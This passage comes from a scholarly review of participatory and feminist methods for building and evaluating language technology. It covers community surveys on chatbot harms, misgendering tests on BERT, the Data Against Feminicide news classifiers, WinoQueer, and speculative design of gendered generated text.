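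Participants sometimes speak for people in a very different position. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked 16 queer attendees of an AI conference to look for harms in four hypothetical systems during a 90-minute workshop. One group pointed out that queer workers who label hateful posts in hostile countries may endanger themselves if they explain why homophobic material distresses them. Testing a model's output would not reveal this harm, because it happens to the people who help build the model. But the group's members had technical AI backgrounds, and interviews with the workers themselves would be better evidence.

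All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Pranav and colleagues concede that their worksheet may have steered the groups to this conclusion. They did not run a technical audit of the same systems, so they cannot show that the workshop found anything an audit would miss.

### Disagreement within a group

Members of the same group can want opposite things from a chatbot. For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about using chatbots for mental health, gender or sexual health, and relationships. They recruited through the online platform Prolific and kept 73 responses, 60 of them from LGBTQ+ people. Of those 60, 36 felt positive about using chatbots and 12 felt negative. Only a third of the 21 transgender respondents felt positive, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents.

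Respondents disagreed about privacy. A lesbian in a rural, religious area said she would rather discuss identifying as non-binary with "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than with someone who might be biased. Another respondent would not mention his gender or sexual orientation to a chatbot because he feared the government might be tracking transgender people. Respondents also disagreed about chatbots that readily agree with their users. One warned that such agreement could lead to dangerous situations. Another went to a chatbot for affirmation as a trans man because looking for it elsewhere could be disheartening, even among LGBTQ people.

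The rural respondent was comparing the model with the people around her, which a bias benchmark cannot measure because it compares a model with an ideal. A model that scores poorly could still be the best source of advice she has. Its answers could also be slanted, and she might not notice.

Adding up the answers is a poor way to decide whose reports should count, because the overall figure of 60% of LGBTQ+ respondents who felt positive hides a large gap between transgender people and the rest. Under standpoint theory, researchers would start with the people who are worst off, but this doesn't settle the question either, because those people can have conflicting needs. A transgender person who fears surveillance and a closeted teenager with nobody to talk to are both vulnerable, and a rule that protects one may hurt the other.

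Someone who felt humiliated by an answer is the best authority on that feeling, but not necessarily on its cause. Participants in the disability focus groups, for example, blamed training data that they could not inspect. One person also cannot speak for everyone in a group. Some people prefer "disabled person" and others "person with a disability", and Gadiraju and colleagues warn that training a model on material from advocacy organisations could favour one school of thought. Their participants suggested that the chatbot ask users what they want. This would work for private conversations, but it would not help when a non-disabled user asks for a story and comes away with a worse opinion of disabled people.

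Researchers also influence whose disagreements become visible. Hobbs and colleagues excluded six responses that were not mainly in English. After a first round, they limited recruitment to the United States, partly because the American responses had been of higher quality. In the disability study, neither the main moderator nor the researcher who first coded the transcripts identified as disabled.

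Belonging to the affected group may matter less for some routine judgments. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations as much as with those by trained members of the disability community. A model might therefore do some of the labelling, although equal agreement on average doesn't mean it makes the same mistakes as people.

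### From finding a harm to counting it

None of these studies can estimate how common a harm is among users in general. The samples are mostly small, and people who volunteer may have stronger opinions than those who don't. Developers have also replaced many of the models studied. Gadiraju and colleagues say they set out to discover what kinds of harm occur, and that others can use the results to build tests and count those harms.

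A small sample can be enough to discover a problem. If 5% of a group would report a problem, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen members reports it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% for 13 people and 94% for 56. But real samples are not random, and if a study includes nobody with the problem, nobody will report it. Dev and colleagues could not have learned about problems specific to Black non-binary people, because none took part in their study.

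The stereotypes that people found in LaMDA also appeared in other models. Phutane and colleagues later counted "inspiration porn" and similar harms in hiring conversations generated by six of them. Researchers would need a new test to find out whether current image generators still add butterflies to tornadoes.

In a single paper, Dev and colleagues reported that respondents named misgendering as a common concern and then measured it in BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave the model sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment", followed by a sentence with a missing pronoun. They varied the wording and used 919 names with little or no association with one gender.

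| Pronoun in the first sentence | Expected pronoun | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| his | he | 86.1% |
| her | she | 78.5% |
| their | they | 52.1% |
| xir | xe | 0% |
| zir | ze | 0% |

The zeros occur because BERT's vocabulary does not include "xe" or "ze". Even in English Wikipedia, "xe" appears only about 4,500 times, mostly as the name of an organisation, while "he" appears more than 15 million times.

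The result for "they" is less certain because the second sentence of the published template has "was feeling sick" after the gap. Unless the researchers changed the verb, BERT may have predicted "they" less often partly because "they was" is ungrammatical in standard English. Someone who uses "they" every day might well have noticed this, which is a practical reason to have community members help write the test as well as name the harm.

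## Building language technology with communities

People who would notice an ungrammatical "they was" in a pronoun test could also help decide what to build. Bardzell calls for this under the quality of participation, and a few teams have tried it with language technology. One of the best-documented attempts produced a system that finds news reports of feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender.

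### A news alert for activists

Governments often keep poor records of feminicide, so activists keep their own, mostly by searching the news. MIT researchers run a project called Data Against Feminicide with an activist group in Uruguay and a Latin American open data organisation. The team interviewed 31 groups that keep such records. The groups' searches returned many irrelevant articles about other violent events, which made the work slow and distressing. The team worked with activists to design a daily email of articles likely to report a feminicide. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) presents the classifiers used to select these articles, as does a chapter of Suresh's doctoral thesis, *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (2023).

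The activists identified the problem and kept the final decision on every case. Their choice of problem was limited because the researchers were asking how digital tools could help. A group that mainly needed money for another member of staff was unlikely to get it through the project.

The first classifiers used logistic regression, which weighs features of a text and outputs a probability. The team worked with Women Count USA to label 399 English articles and with Feminicidio Uruguay to label 424 Spanish ones. On articles held back from training, the English model was right 84.8% of the time and the Spanish model 81.6%.

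Seven groups tried the system for eight weeks in 2021. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports how strongly they agreed each week that the tools had made their work easier, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the group records | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
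| Black women killed by police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a region (four groups) | 3.86 |

An activist who records Indigenous cases reported "spending more time than usual trawling through potential additions". The accuracy figures had not indicated this problem. Dogan suggests that the training articles may have included too few Black and Indigenous victims, and that journalists write about these victims differently or not at all.

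### Models for two groups

The team then built separate models with two of the dissatisfied groups. The Sovereign Bodies Institute records Indigenous cases, and the African American Policy Forum records police violence against Black women. Each model was built to identify articles relevant to that group, rather than articles reporting feminicide in general. The groups supplied articles from their own databases as positive examples.

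This was not enough. The Forum's model returned many reports of Black men killed by police, because it had seen few articles about police violence that the Forum did not want. The researchers added such near misses, partly from existing databases of police killings and partly from the system's own mistakes. They also gave every article two labels. For the Forum, these were whether it involved police violence and whether it reported a feminicide, and 249 of 742 articles had both. The most successful model multiplied two probabilities:

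P(both) = P(police violence) × P(feminicide | police violence)

One classifier learned the first probability from all the articles, and another learned the second from only the articles about police violence. A report about a woman shot by police might get 0.95 and 0.9, for a product of about 0.86, which is above the system's default threshold of 0.75. A report about a man might get 0.95 and 0.1, for a product of about 0.10.

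The table compares this with two simpler models. The ranking score is the chance that a model places a random relevant article above a random irrelevant one.

| Model | Forum: ranking score | Forum: relevant in top 100 | Institute: ranking score | Institute: relevant in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, one combined label | 0.913 | 97 | 0.941 | 96 |
| Two classifiers, both trained on all articles | 0.931 | 96 | 0.954 | 95 |
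| Two classifiers, one trained only on related articles | 0.944 | 99 | 0.959 | 97 |

Suresh attributes the improvement over a single classifier to the extra labels. Some of it may instead come from how the models turned text into numbers, since the two-classifier models used a different method for each label and the single classifier used only one.

Results in daily use were much worse than these. Over about two weeks in December 2021, 12 of the 37 articles sent for the Forum described Black women killed by police, and 10 of the 20 sent for the Institute described specific cases. This was still a large improvement on the old model, which had found almost no relevant articles in two months.

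The drop occurs mostly because relevant articles are much rarer in the stream than in the training collection. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of relevant articles and wrongly accepts 2% of the others. On the Forum's training collection, where a third of the articles are relevant, about 96% of the articles it accepts would be relevant. In a stream of 10,000 articles with 10 relevant ones, it would accept 9 of those and about 200 others, so only about 4% would be relevant.

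The team added 30 of the mistakes to the Forum's training data. One of the model's test scores then fell by 6%, probably because the test had become harder, but the model made fewer new mistakes in use. A developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the improved model.

The researchers did not label race, because articles often omit it and guessing it from names or photographs is ethically doubtful. As a result, the Forum's model could not be trained to find Black women specifically. News reports also often misgender trans victims, and a classifier can learn the error. The classifiers' main technical weakness was that they confused victims with killers and relatives. A current language model should do this much less often, but it would still miss deaths that no newspaper reported.

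### What the activists gained and lost

Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues report in *News as Data for Activists* that 26 groups had set up alerts by 2022. Groups that record all feminicides said they regularly found new cases. Women Count USA found 38 in one week, some from sources its founder had never seen. An Argentine group said the system saved time and "the emotional burden".

The burden fell more heavily on the groups that record racialised killings. They gave their time to surveys and focus groups while the tool was making their work harder. Many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish through Facebook, text messages or PDF files, which the system could not read. A news archive that the system relied on also broke down in late 2021. None of the groups could fix it, and their alerts delivered no content for more than three months.

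The project has continued. According to the website of Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, it includes work with five Brazilian human rights organisations and a new collaboration with Femicide Count Kenya. The researchers have also started to ask whether software could help journalists report these killings more responsibly.

### Flagging bias in archive catalogues

In some projects, it is hard to work out who has a stake in a text. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for this. Researchers list themselves and the people who produced the data, provide access to it, use it or appear in it. They record which of these people hold power over the others, then ask what the research includes and excludes, how it defines knowledge, and who could gain power from it.

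Ideally, people from every group take part in the research. If researchers cannot reach some groups, they write a "data biography" covering who collected the data, where, when, how and why. Under this method, researchers start with marginalised people but also weigh every group's insights equally. The method includes no guidance on what to do if an archive and the people in its records disagree about a phrase.

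Havens and colleagues applied the method to the catalogue of a Scottish archive. One entry describes Dr Susan Binnie Anderson, born in 1898, as a young married woman with two small children who struggled to keep her medical career going. It adds that she twice tried to return to full-time medicine, "but this just wasn't to be". Although the entry contains no insult, it treats her difficulty as natural and does not mention how medicine treated mothers or whether her husband's career suffered.

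Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, trained models to flag gender-biased descriptions in archives. They did not try to remove the language, as most debiasing research would, because that could destroy evidence of how earlier cataloguers thought. They then held a workshop where librarians, archivists and other heritage professionals evaluated the models. Heritage institutions have a practical need for such help, since the Library of Congress alone adds about 10,000 items to its collections every day.

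The models broadened the professionals' understanding of bias in their collections but could not identify that bias reliably or completely. The professionals saw bias as inevitable and dependent on context. Havens and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that all language is biased, so the workshop is better evidence of what archivists think than of whether they are right. The professionals evaluated existing models, so they had less influence over the task than the activists did.

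### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Reasonable people could disagree about whether the entry on Dr Anderson is biased. Developers usually settle such cases by majority vote. If three of five annotators call the entry biased, the training label becomes "biased" and does not record the other two opinions.

A simple alternative is to use the proportion, 0.6, as the label. During training, the developer then minimises

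loss = −[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability that the entry is biased. The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so the model learns that the case is disputed. However, 0.6 does not show who disagreed. If all the women said yes and all the men said no, that would matter. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues have trained models that predict each annotator's label separately, which keeps this information until someone has to make a decision.

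Keeping every label does not always help, because some disagreements come from haste or unclear instructions. Annotators' reasons can help separate these from real differences in judgment. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reimagining Data Work* recording those reasons and each annotator's confidence. They ran the later feminicide project on journalism, in which 79 people from 35 countries helped label harmful and constructive reporting.

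At first the researchers wanted one list of categories for everyone, but participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. The list also caused problems in translation. Its English version gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, which Spanish speakers understood as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women.

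The team then held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached what Gao, Cruxên and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for a particular tool in a particular setting. The English speakers came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya and found it much harder to agree. Even the Spanish speakers' consensus depended on who took part. Nearly everyone shared feminist commitments, and newspaper editors might have rejected some of the categories.

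### A benchmark from a community survey

Virginia Felkner and colleagues (2023) used a community's knowledge to write a test instead of training labels. For *WinoQueer*, a benchmark of bias against LGBTQ+ people, they surveyed members of the community about harmful stereotypes. They put the answers into templates with different names, pronouns and identities, which produced about 45,000 sentence pairs. A pair might contain the claim that bisexual people are greedy and the same claim about straight people. The scoring works as in CrowS-Pairs.

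The items differ from those in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs mainly in the source of their stereotypes. Unlike the crowd workers who wrote those benchmarks, survey respondents could report what people had said about them, including prejudices against particular groups that an outsider might not know. Bisexual and asexual people, for example, face different insults. The templates also ensure that the two sentences in a pair differ only in the group named, which avoids many of the faults in the older benchmarks.

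The models available at the time generally showed considerable anti-queer bias. Further training on text about or by LGBTQ+ people reduced this bias somewhat. Social media posts by members of the community helped more than news articles about them. This suggests that who writes the training text matters as well as its subject, although posts and news articles also differ in style.

The score is not a complete measure of prejudice, even though respondents know which stereotypes hurt. A model may link bisexual people with greed because its training data contains many posts complaining about that stereotype. The models tested were also older than today's chatbots, which may avoid a stereotyping sentence in conversation but still give it a high probability.

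### Who benefits from participation

Mona Sloane and colleagues object that "participation" covers very different arrangements. As Suresh summarises their argument, people already participate in most machine learning as unacknowledged and badly paid workers, labelling data or writing text that companies collect without their knowledge. Other projects consult people at a few points but leave the decisions with the developers. Sloane and colleagues contrast both with long-term relationships that benefit everyone involved. In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) similarly warn that participation can be extractive or can make a project look more legitimate.

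By this standard, a survey like WinoQueer's and a single workshop with archivists are both consultation. Consultation may be enough for a benchmark, where respondents give up a little time and might not want to do more. It is harder to defend when a company uses the results to advertise a chatbot, because respondents cannot stop the company. The usual remedies are to pay participants, let them veto a project, and give them lasting ownership of what they helped to make.

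Pay is the easiest to arrange, but Gao, Cruxên and colleagues still struggled with it. The 50 people at their first workshop received nothing. Later participants got $60 for a preparatory meeting and a workshop, or $100 if they led a discussion. Those who then labelled articles on their own got $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five. Someone who labelled 60 articles received at most about $3 for each. The researchers disliked rewarding productivity but paid partly by volume. They set the rates without asking the participants, because they did not want to burden them with a decision that was already largely constrained by budgets and payment systems.

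A veto requires more from researchers, who may have promised a funder a working system. The workshops at least left open whether to build anything with AI. Participants worried that it would make stories more alike or invent facts, and one hoped the discussions might make the AI tool unnecessary. But participants who are free to object may still be unable to stop the project. They can protect themselves by leaving, but others may then build the system without them.

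Ownership matters most after the research ends. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that universities own the servers behind the feminicide alerts and that questions of governance and responsibility are unresolved. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers to build speech recognition for their language and kept control of the data instead of handing it to an outside company. But Te Hiku is an established organisation with technical staff. A small group of volunteers who record killings in their spare time might not want to run servers, so ownership would help them only if it came with funding.

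Asking people to do more can also burden them. About 45 people attended the Spanish and English workshops, and 28 continued with the labelling. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues conclude that people should be able to choose how much they take part, especially when the work involves reading about murders.

### How much one project can prove

Activists and researchers built a useful classifier together in the feminicide project, but this does not prove that participation made the classifier better. Collecting near misses and retraining on mistakes are standard techniques that an ordinary engineering team could have used. Such a team could also have found the classifier's problem with racialised killings by testing it with more users, though it might have seen no reason to spend months on two small groups.

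Researchers could isolate the effect of participation by giving two teams the same budget and the same archive of past cases, but having only one team work with activists. They could then count how many new cases each system found and how many hours the activists spent, including time in meetings. Nobody has done this for the feminicide alerts. Dogan, who worked on them, concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent a model from failing people who face several overlapping disadvantages.

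Such a trial would not settle whether activists should have a say in tools for their own work, because they could have a right to influence those tools even if the other team's classifier found more cases.

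## Speculative design with generated text

Activists could judge the feminicide alerts because the alerts existed, but building them took a lot of work. Speculative design takes much less work. Designers make a fictional product, text or scenario to examine a technology and ask what values it would embody. In design fiction, one branch of speculative design, they put an invented object into a story where it works, so that readers can imagine living with it before anyone has built it.

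A fiction can be evidence that an option exists, or that people have been taking something for granted. One plausible invented headline that assigns housework differently than usual is enough to show readers that the usual wording was a choice. But even a hundred such headlines would not show how often newspapers use the usual wording or whether the alternative changes anyone's mind, because the writer of a fiction decides what happens in it.

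### Adhering, steering and queering

In *Adhering, Steering, and Queering*, Strengers, Qu and colleagues (2020) used this approach to ask how software that generates text should treat gender. They applied three of Bardzell's six qualities: pluralism, advocacy and self-disclosure. They set aside participation, ecology and embodiment, which they thought related more to how people develop and use a system than to the text itself.

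Adhering means following the usual practice of removing signs of gender while keeping as much other information as possible. A program could look up a gendered word in an ontology, a database of which things are kinds of other things, and substitute a more general word. "I went home with my wife" would become "I went home with my partner". This loses some information, and the new sentence may sound unnatural. The removal may also be incomplete. Strengers and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program that predicted people's occupations from online biographies was still biased after researchers deleted first names and gendered pronouns.

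Steering means pushing against the current norm, for example by making the computer scientists in generated text women. The proposed technique is style transfer, in which software rewrites a text in another style but keeps its meaning; here the "style" would be the author's gender. Nobody has a collection of correctly steered texts to compare the results with, so developers would have to check them with a classifier that predicts the author's gender. This check is weak because a program might pass it by adding pronouns, which women used more than men in one study of social media. Readers may not notice the added pronouns as feminine. Developers could instead ask people which of two texts is more obviously gendered, but it would be hard to do this without reproducing stereotypes.

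Queering means unsettling the categories themselves. One example is Kai, a banking chatbot that responds to questions about its gender with humour about being software. To generate such text, Strengers and colleagues suggest making word choice more random by raising its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. If each word has a probability of one third, the entropy rises to about 1.58 bits, and the two unusual words appear far more often. Too much randomness produces nonsense or new sexist remarks, so the program would choose only among closely related words. Developers could also set a minimum probability for each gender, so that a text about doctors would not always use "he".

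### Job advertisements, headlines and chatbots

Strengers and colleagues tried the three approaches on three scenarios. They chose kinds of generated text that were already in public use, widely studied, and criticized for gendered results. They also wanted the scenarios to contrast. Job advertisements have a large commercial impact, news is among the most studied kinds of generated text, and chatbots are extremely common.

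| Approach | Job advertisement | Headline about housework | Chatbot assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhering | Neutral wording | "Everyone needs to do their bit around the home, study finds" | No female name and no promise of "fun" |
| Steering | Stereotypically feminine wording, to attract women | "Men need to do their equal share of the housework, study finds" | A male assistant |
| Queering | A request for "cat, dog, or robot skills" | "Should children do all the housework, study asks" | Sam, which presents itself as software without a gender |

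The original headline is "Men need to do more to help around the home, study finds". The word "help" implies that housework is women's responsibility and that men only assist. The adhering version avoids this implication by not mentioning gender, but it also omits the finding that men do less housework than women. A bias test that counted references to men and women would not detect a problem in this version.

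The steering version keeps the men and drops "help", and Strengers and colleagues consider it the most suitable of the three. They think the queering version might provoke useful discussion but could distract from the inequality between men and women.

These rewrites also risk being inaccurate. If a real study had found that men do less housework than women, the adhering version would misreport it, and the queering version would attribute to the researchers a question they never asked. Even the steering version, like the original, presents a judgment about what men "need to do" as a finding. The headline "Men do less housework than women, study finds" would identify the inequality without that judgment.

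The best approach depends on the scenario. Neutral wording is already common in job advertisements, and research that Strengers and colleagues cite suggests it makes people of all genders feel more welcome. With the chatbot, Bardzell's qualities of pluralism and self-disclosure conflict. A male assistant serves pluralism by going against a stereotype, but its self-disclosure is poor because it still presents software as a person. Sam avoids both the stereotype and the presentation of software as a person.

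Strengers and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none of this with users. They wrote the examples in conversations among themselves and say that other people's input would have helped. They also note that the examples assume a Western and largely heterosexual understanding of gender. Someone outside the team might have pointed out, for instance, that the headline has little relevance to a household of two women.

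### What current models make easy

Most of the technical obstacles have shrunk since 2020, when Strengers and colleagues described computational creativity in language as "in its infancy". Without an ontology or style-transfer program, a journalist can now give a chatbot the original headline and ask for a version that mentions no gender, one that makes the inequality explicit, or a playful one, and then ask for something milder. Queer artists found that GPT-4's writing was relentlessly positive and tended to avoid sex, so company filters may now be a bigger obstacle to queering than a lack of creativity.

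However good the model is, someone has to decide which norm to push against. Strengers and colleagues describe steering as a way to raise the status of a marginalised gender, but one of their examples is to portray nurses as men. This would challenge a stereotype, but it might also draw more men into one of the professions where women do well. The decision depends on whether the aim is to break the stereotype or to improve women's position.

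It is also unclear how to steer the generated text without relying on stereotypes. Writing an advertisement in "feminine" language requires assumptions about what women like to read. A woman looking for an engineering job might find the result patronising, even if it is fluent.

Strengers and colleagues also want to reverse Larson's guideline that language researchers should use gender as a variable only when their question requires it. They would make gender a variable in all research on text generation. This would make inequality harder to overlook, but it could also mean collecting more data about people's gender, which some transgender users have good reason to withhold.

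### Is steering manipulation?

Readers who don't know that a company has adjusted a text to change their views cannot take this into account. Strengers and colleagues recognise that developers could steer in secret, for example by making every chatbot male without explaining why. They therefore call for self-disclosure, in which developers make their assumptions and approach to gender public. They also say that an employer that steers its job advertisements should have an explicit policy on gender and inclusion.

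They also argue that generated text always reinforces or disrupts existing ideas about gender, so leaving it alone is not neutral. This is a good reason to consider gender when designing a system, but it does not justify steering the text secretly. Their answer is incomplete, since they leave open whether disclosure matters in every situation. Few applicants will read a company's policy before its advertisement, so a note next to the text would be more honest than a disclosure in the policy. Disclosure would not make all steering acceptable. They suggest that feminine wording could discourage men from applying, which might break discrimination law in some countries.

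Companies have since tried something similar with images. *The Data Is of Us but Not Us* (Jones, 2024) describes how Google's Gemini and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 edited users' prompts to make the pictures more diverse. Many users objected, and some looked for ways to stop the edits. It is unclear from their complaints whether they disliked the diversity or having their prompts changed. Showing users the edited prompt and letting them reject it would address the second objection.

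### Nine projects that leave the bias in

In *Slanted Speculations*, Benabdallah, Alexander and colleagues (2022) treat the bias of machine learning as a material that designers can use. Their approach comes from textiles, where cloth cut on the bias, diagonally to the weave, stretches and drapes in ways it otherwise would not. They present nine projects from a University of Washington course, three made with physical materials, four with images and two with text. They deliberately offer no recommendations for making systems less biased.

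The physical projects turn personal data into objects. One designer made a print with her coffee spoon every morning for six days. Another burned incense sticks whose heights matched the calories she had burned each day, and observed that the language of dieting treats food as "something to destroy". A third cut a piece of felt for each time she unlocked her phone.

Two of the image projects used generators trained on particular cultural material. One produced versions of a Filipino weaving pattern that people often compare to Western art of the 1960s, and the other encoded lines by the poet Audre Lorde in pictures of braided hair. In a third project, a dating game, players pay to unlock the childhood memories of an artificial partner. In the fourth, a designer removed resort buildings and speedboats from an image of the land around a historical Gullah grave site. The Gullah, who are descendants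 of West and Central Africans, lost much of their land in the Carolinas to developers.

One of the two text projects is a manual for growing a bed in the way termites build their nests. The other, designed by Lacey Jacoby, bears directly on language technology. Jacoby had noticed that Google Translate turned an Indonesian sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is president". Her prototype translates English into Japanese and then asks for details such as the speakers' ages, job titles and relationship, because these affect how polite the Japanese should be. The questions show users how many assumptions machine translation normally relies on, but few people will want to answer them every time they translate an email.

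Jacoby's prototype looks like an improvement to the system, despite the collection's stated aim. This is probably a strength, because a developer could test it by counting how often the extra questions lead to a better translation. The other projects are harder to assess. The designers, who are among the paper's authors, describe what they learned from making these objects, but the paper includes no reactions from an audience, so it does not show whether anyone else would learn the same things.

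### Chatbots trained on one person's messages

Mirabelle Jones, an artist who did doctoral research in computer science at the University of Copenhagen, also studied the audience. In "speculative participatory art-based research", Jones makes an artwork about a technology, invites people to use it or create their own version, then analyses interviews, questionnaires and notes for patterns in how they made sense of it. In one project, performance artists carried out instructions generated by GPT-3. One artist, told to look around carefully with her ears, made a headpiece covered in eyes. In another project, five people wrote letters to a version of themselves who had made a different choice in life, and each received a reply from a deepfake with their own face.

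The project closest to steering used fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Jones fine-tuned GPT-3 on the social media conversations of the trans feminist writer Gorjeoux Moon and the Black queer filmmaker Leslie Foster. Jones and co-authors then held four workshops in 2022 and 2023, with 10, 17, 8 and 15 participants. Participants talked to ordinary GPT-3 and to either Foster's chatbot or one trained on their own messages. In three of the workshops, they could choose prepared questions about sustainability, capitalism or religious freedom.

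Participants found ordinary GPT-3 informative but evasive, "a bit like a politician". Most preferred the personalised chatbots, which seemed to have opinions and a sense of humour, even though these often repeated themselves or produced nonsense. Some participants began to call them "he" or "she". Several compared their own chatbot to a mirror, and one found the effect "quite creepy".

Foster's chatbot got a more mixed reception. Many enjoyed its directness, but it kept returning to the same topics, and one participant complained that it brought up "sex work, magnets, and universal basic income" whatever the question. Jones concludes that a chatbot that pushes values on people without regard for their position is more likely to make them dismiss those values than reflect on them. If so, a steered chatbot could fail even if its values are good and its developers disclose them.

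The workshops cannot establish this, because Foster's chatbot was incoherent as well as opinionated, and it kept bringing up magnets, which would be annoying whatever its politics. Most participants who used it had also failed to train their own chatbot, so they may have differed from the others in technical skill or patience. A better comparison would randomly assign people to equally fluent chatbots, some with familiar values and some with unfamiliar ones. That would be much easier with current models than with GPT-3.

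The setting also affects how people respond to an artwork. Jones exhibited a recorded conversation between Jones and a deepfake of Jones in two galleries and at a technology conference at MIT. Most visitors to the first gallery watched the whole eight-minute story. At the conference, people mainly asked how Jones had made it and tried to work out which speaker was fake, and most guessed wrong. Someone who had seen only the conference audience might have concluded that people care how deepfakes work but not what the characters say.

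### Stories written in turns

A speculative designer can also let participants invent the technology. In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) did this with ten Black Americans aged 18 to 34, who had all used AI writing tools and taken part in an earlier study. Each attended one of two 90-minute online workshops and received a $50 voucher. The lead author, who is also Black American, ran both workshops.

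The procedure, "Exquisite Tellings", is based on a Surrealist game in which several people draw parts of one figure without seeing the whole. The facilitator asked participants to imagine a future in which AI and society coexist harmoniously. One person wrote the introduction to a story, another wrote the climax, and a third wrote the conclusion without seeing the introduction. Participants rotated roles so that everyone wrote each part of a story, and then they discussed the results. The researchers analysed the stories and discussions and invited participants to comment on their interpretations.

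The prompt asked for harmony, but the technology in the stories kept breaking down. In one story, an AI assistant cooks the wrong meals and mixes up a student's appointments, so the student turns to a paper calendar and to neighbours. In another, a woman's smart glasses cannot recognise another person's accent, and that person storms off. Basoah and colleagues call this "hopeful failure" because the characters rediscover their own abilities or their community when the technology stops working. They suggest judging a system both by how often it fails and by how well it supports people's ways of coping with its failures.

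Some of the stories also dealt with consent. In one, a character buys a computer chip, puts it under her skin and can later remove it. In two others, people rebel against authorities that force AI into their brains. Participants also connected the story about the glasses to their own lives. One said that people do not always understand her dialect, and another worried that speakers of languages AI leaves out would have to switch to English.

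Some of these results may come from the procedure. Stories usually need a crisis, and the facilitator asked for a climax, so a breakdown was an obvious thing to write about. One participant remarked that few films about technology are entirely positive. The workshops also began with a reminder of an earlier session in which participants had discussed cultural exclusion and the erasure of African American English, so it is less surprising that dialect came up. Stories from the same workshop also resembled one another. Those from the first were mostly about everyday devices, while those from the second featured a centaur, a vampire and a cat. The ten stories that Basoah and colleagues discuss are therefore not independent opinions.

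Even so, developers could use ideas from the stories. Accuracy tests on African American English can measure how often a speech recogniser fails, but not what the speaker does next. The story about the glasses suggests checking whether people can easily carry on a conversation after the software fails. This is worth checking even if the participants were not typical. Basoah and colleagues acknowledge that older people and Black people outside the United States might imagine quite different futures.

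### Turning a fiction into an experiment

Strengers and colleagues think HCI may need new standards of success, because people may at first dislike a design that challenges a stereotype but later come to respect it. This is plausible, but if designers treat praise as evidence that a design works and complaints as evidence that it has challenged a norm, no reaction would count against it. Designers can avoid this by deciding in advance which result would make them abandon an idea.

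Researchers could test the housework headline by randomly assigning readers one of the four versions. A week later, they could ask the readers who should be responsible for housework, what the study had found and how much they trusted the newspaper. If the steering version had no more effect on readers' views than the original but made them trust the paper less, an editor would have a good reason not to use it. One headline probably has a very small effect, so the experiment would need thousands of readers, or a smaller group who saw steered headlines for several months.

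## Choosing deviant, marginal or harmful use cases

Researchers planning an experiment or a workshop have to pick a few of a system's thousands of uses to study. Feminist and social-justice researchers often pick unusual uses, which they may describe as marginal, deviant or harmful, even though typical uses are easy to find and affect the most people. "Marginal", "deviant" and "harmful" mean different things, and a team that confuses them can recommend the wrong remedy.

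### Three words for unusual uses

A marginal use case involves people whom the designers did not assume as typical users. A deviant use case breaks a social norm or the designers' expectations, whether or not it hurts anyone. A harmful use case injures the user or someone else, whether or not it breaks a norm. A single use can be all three, but often it is not:

| Use | Marginal? | Deviant? | Harmful? |
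|---|---|---|---|
| An adult writes consensual erotic fiction with a chatbot | Not on some services | Yes, under many companies' rules | Not in itself |
| A speaker of African American English posts a greeting, and a toxicity filter removes it | Yes | No, although the filter flags it | The filter harms the speaker |
| A man follows his wife's movements with a family location app | No | Not by the designers' expectations | Yes |

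The erotic writer is not unusual, since Kieserman and colleagues found that many people use Character.AI for romantic or intimate role-play. The dialect speaker has done something ordinary, and the filter's mistake causes the harm. The husband may be the app's ideal customer, because he pays for the family plan and his activity looks the same as that of a parent checking that a child got home.

The writer may need a setting that lets adults opt in to sexual content, the speaker needs a better filter, and the wife needs an app that its owner cannot so easily use against her. If a company calls all three cases "misuse" and tightens its rules, it will restrict the writer and probably flag the speaker more often, but it won't stop the husband, because he has broken no rule the company can detect.

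### Who decides what is deviant

In *Outsiders* (1963), the sociologist Howard Becker drew on studies of marijuana users and dance musicians to argue that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, whom they then treat as outsiders. On this view, which became known as labelling theory, deviance is not a property of an act. Becker also distinguished breaking a rule from getting a reputation for breaking it. Some people are "falsely accused", while others are "secret deviants" whose rule-breaking nobody notices.

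In Becker's terms, the dialect speaker is falsely accused, and the husband is a secret deviant, at least to people who disapprove of men tracking their wives. A researcher who took cases from a platform's records of violations would therefore find the dialect speaker but not the husband.

Rules also vary from place to place, but a platform may apply one set everywhere. Barwulor, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Disadvantaged in the American-dominated Internet*, interviewed 29 sex workers in Germany and Switzerland, where sex work is legal. They concluded that mainstream platforms build in American moral values and so discriminate against people whose work is legal where they live. The developers of services made specifically for sex work had not involved sex workers in the design, and some assumed that every client was a man and every worker a woman.

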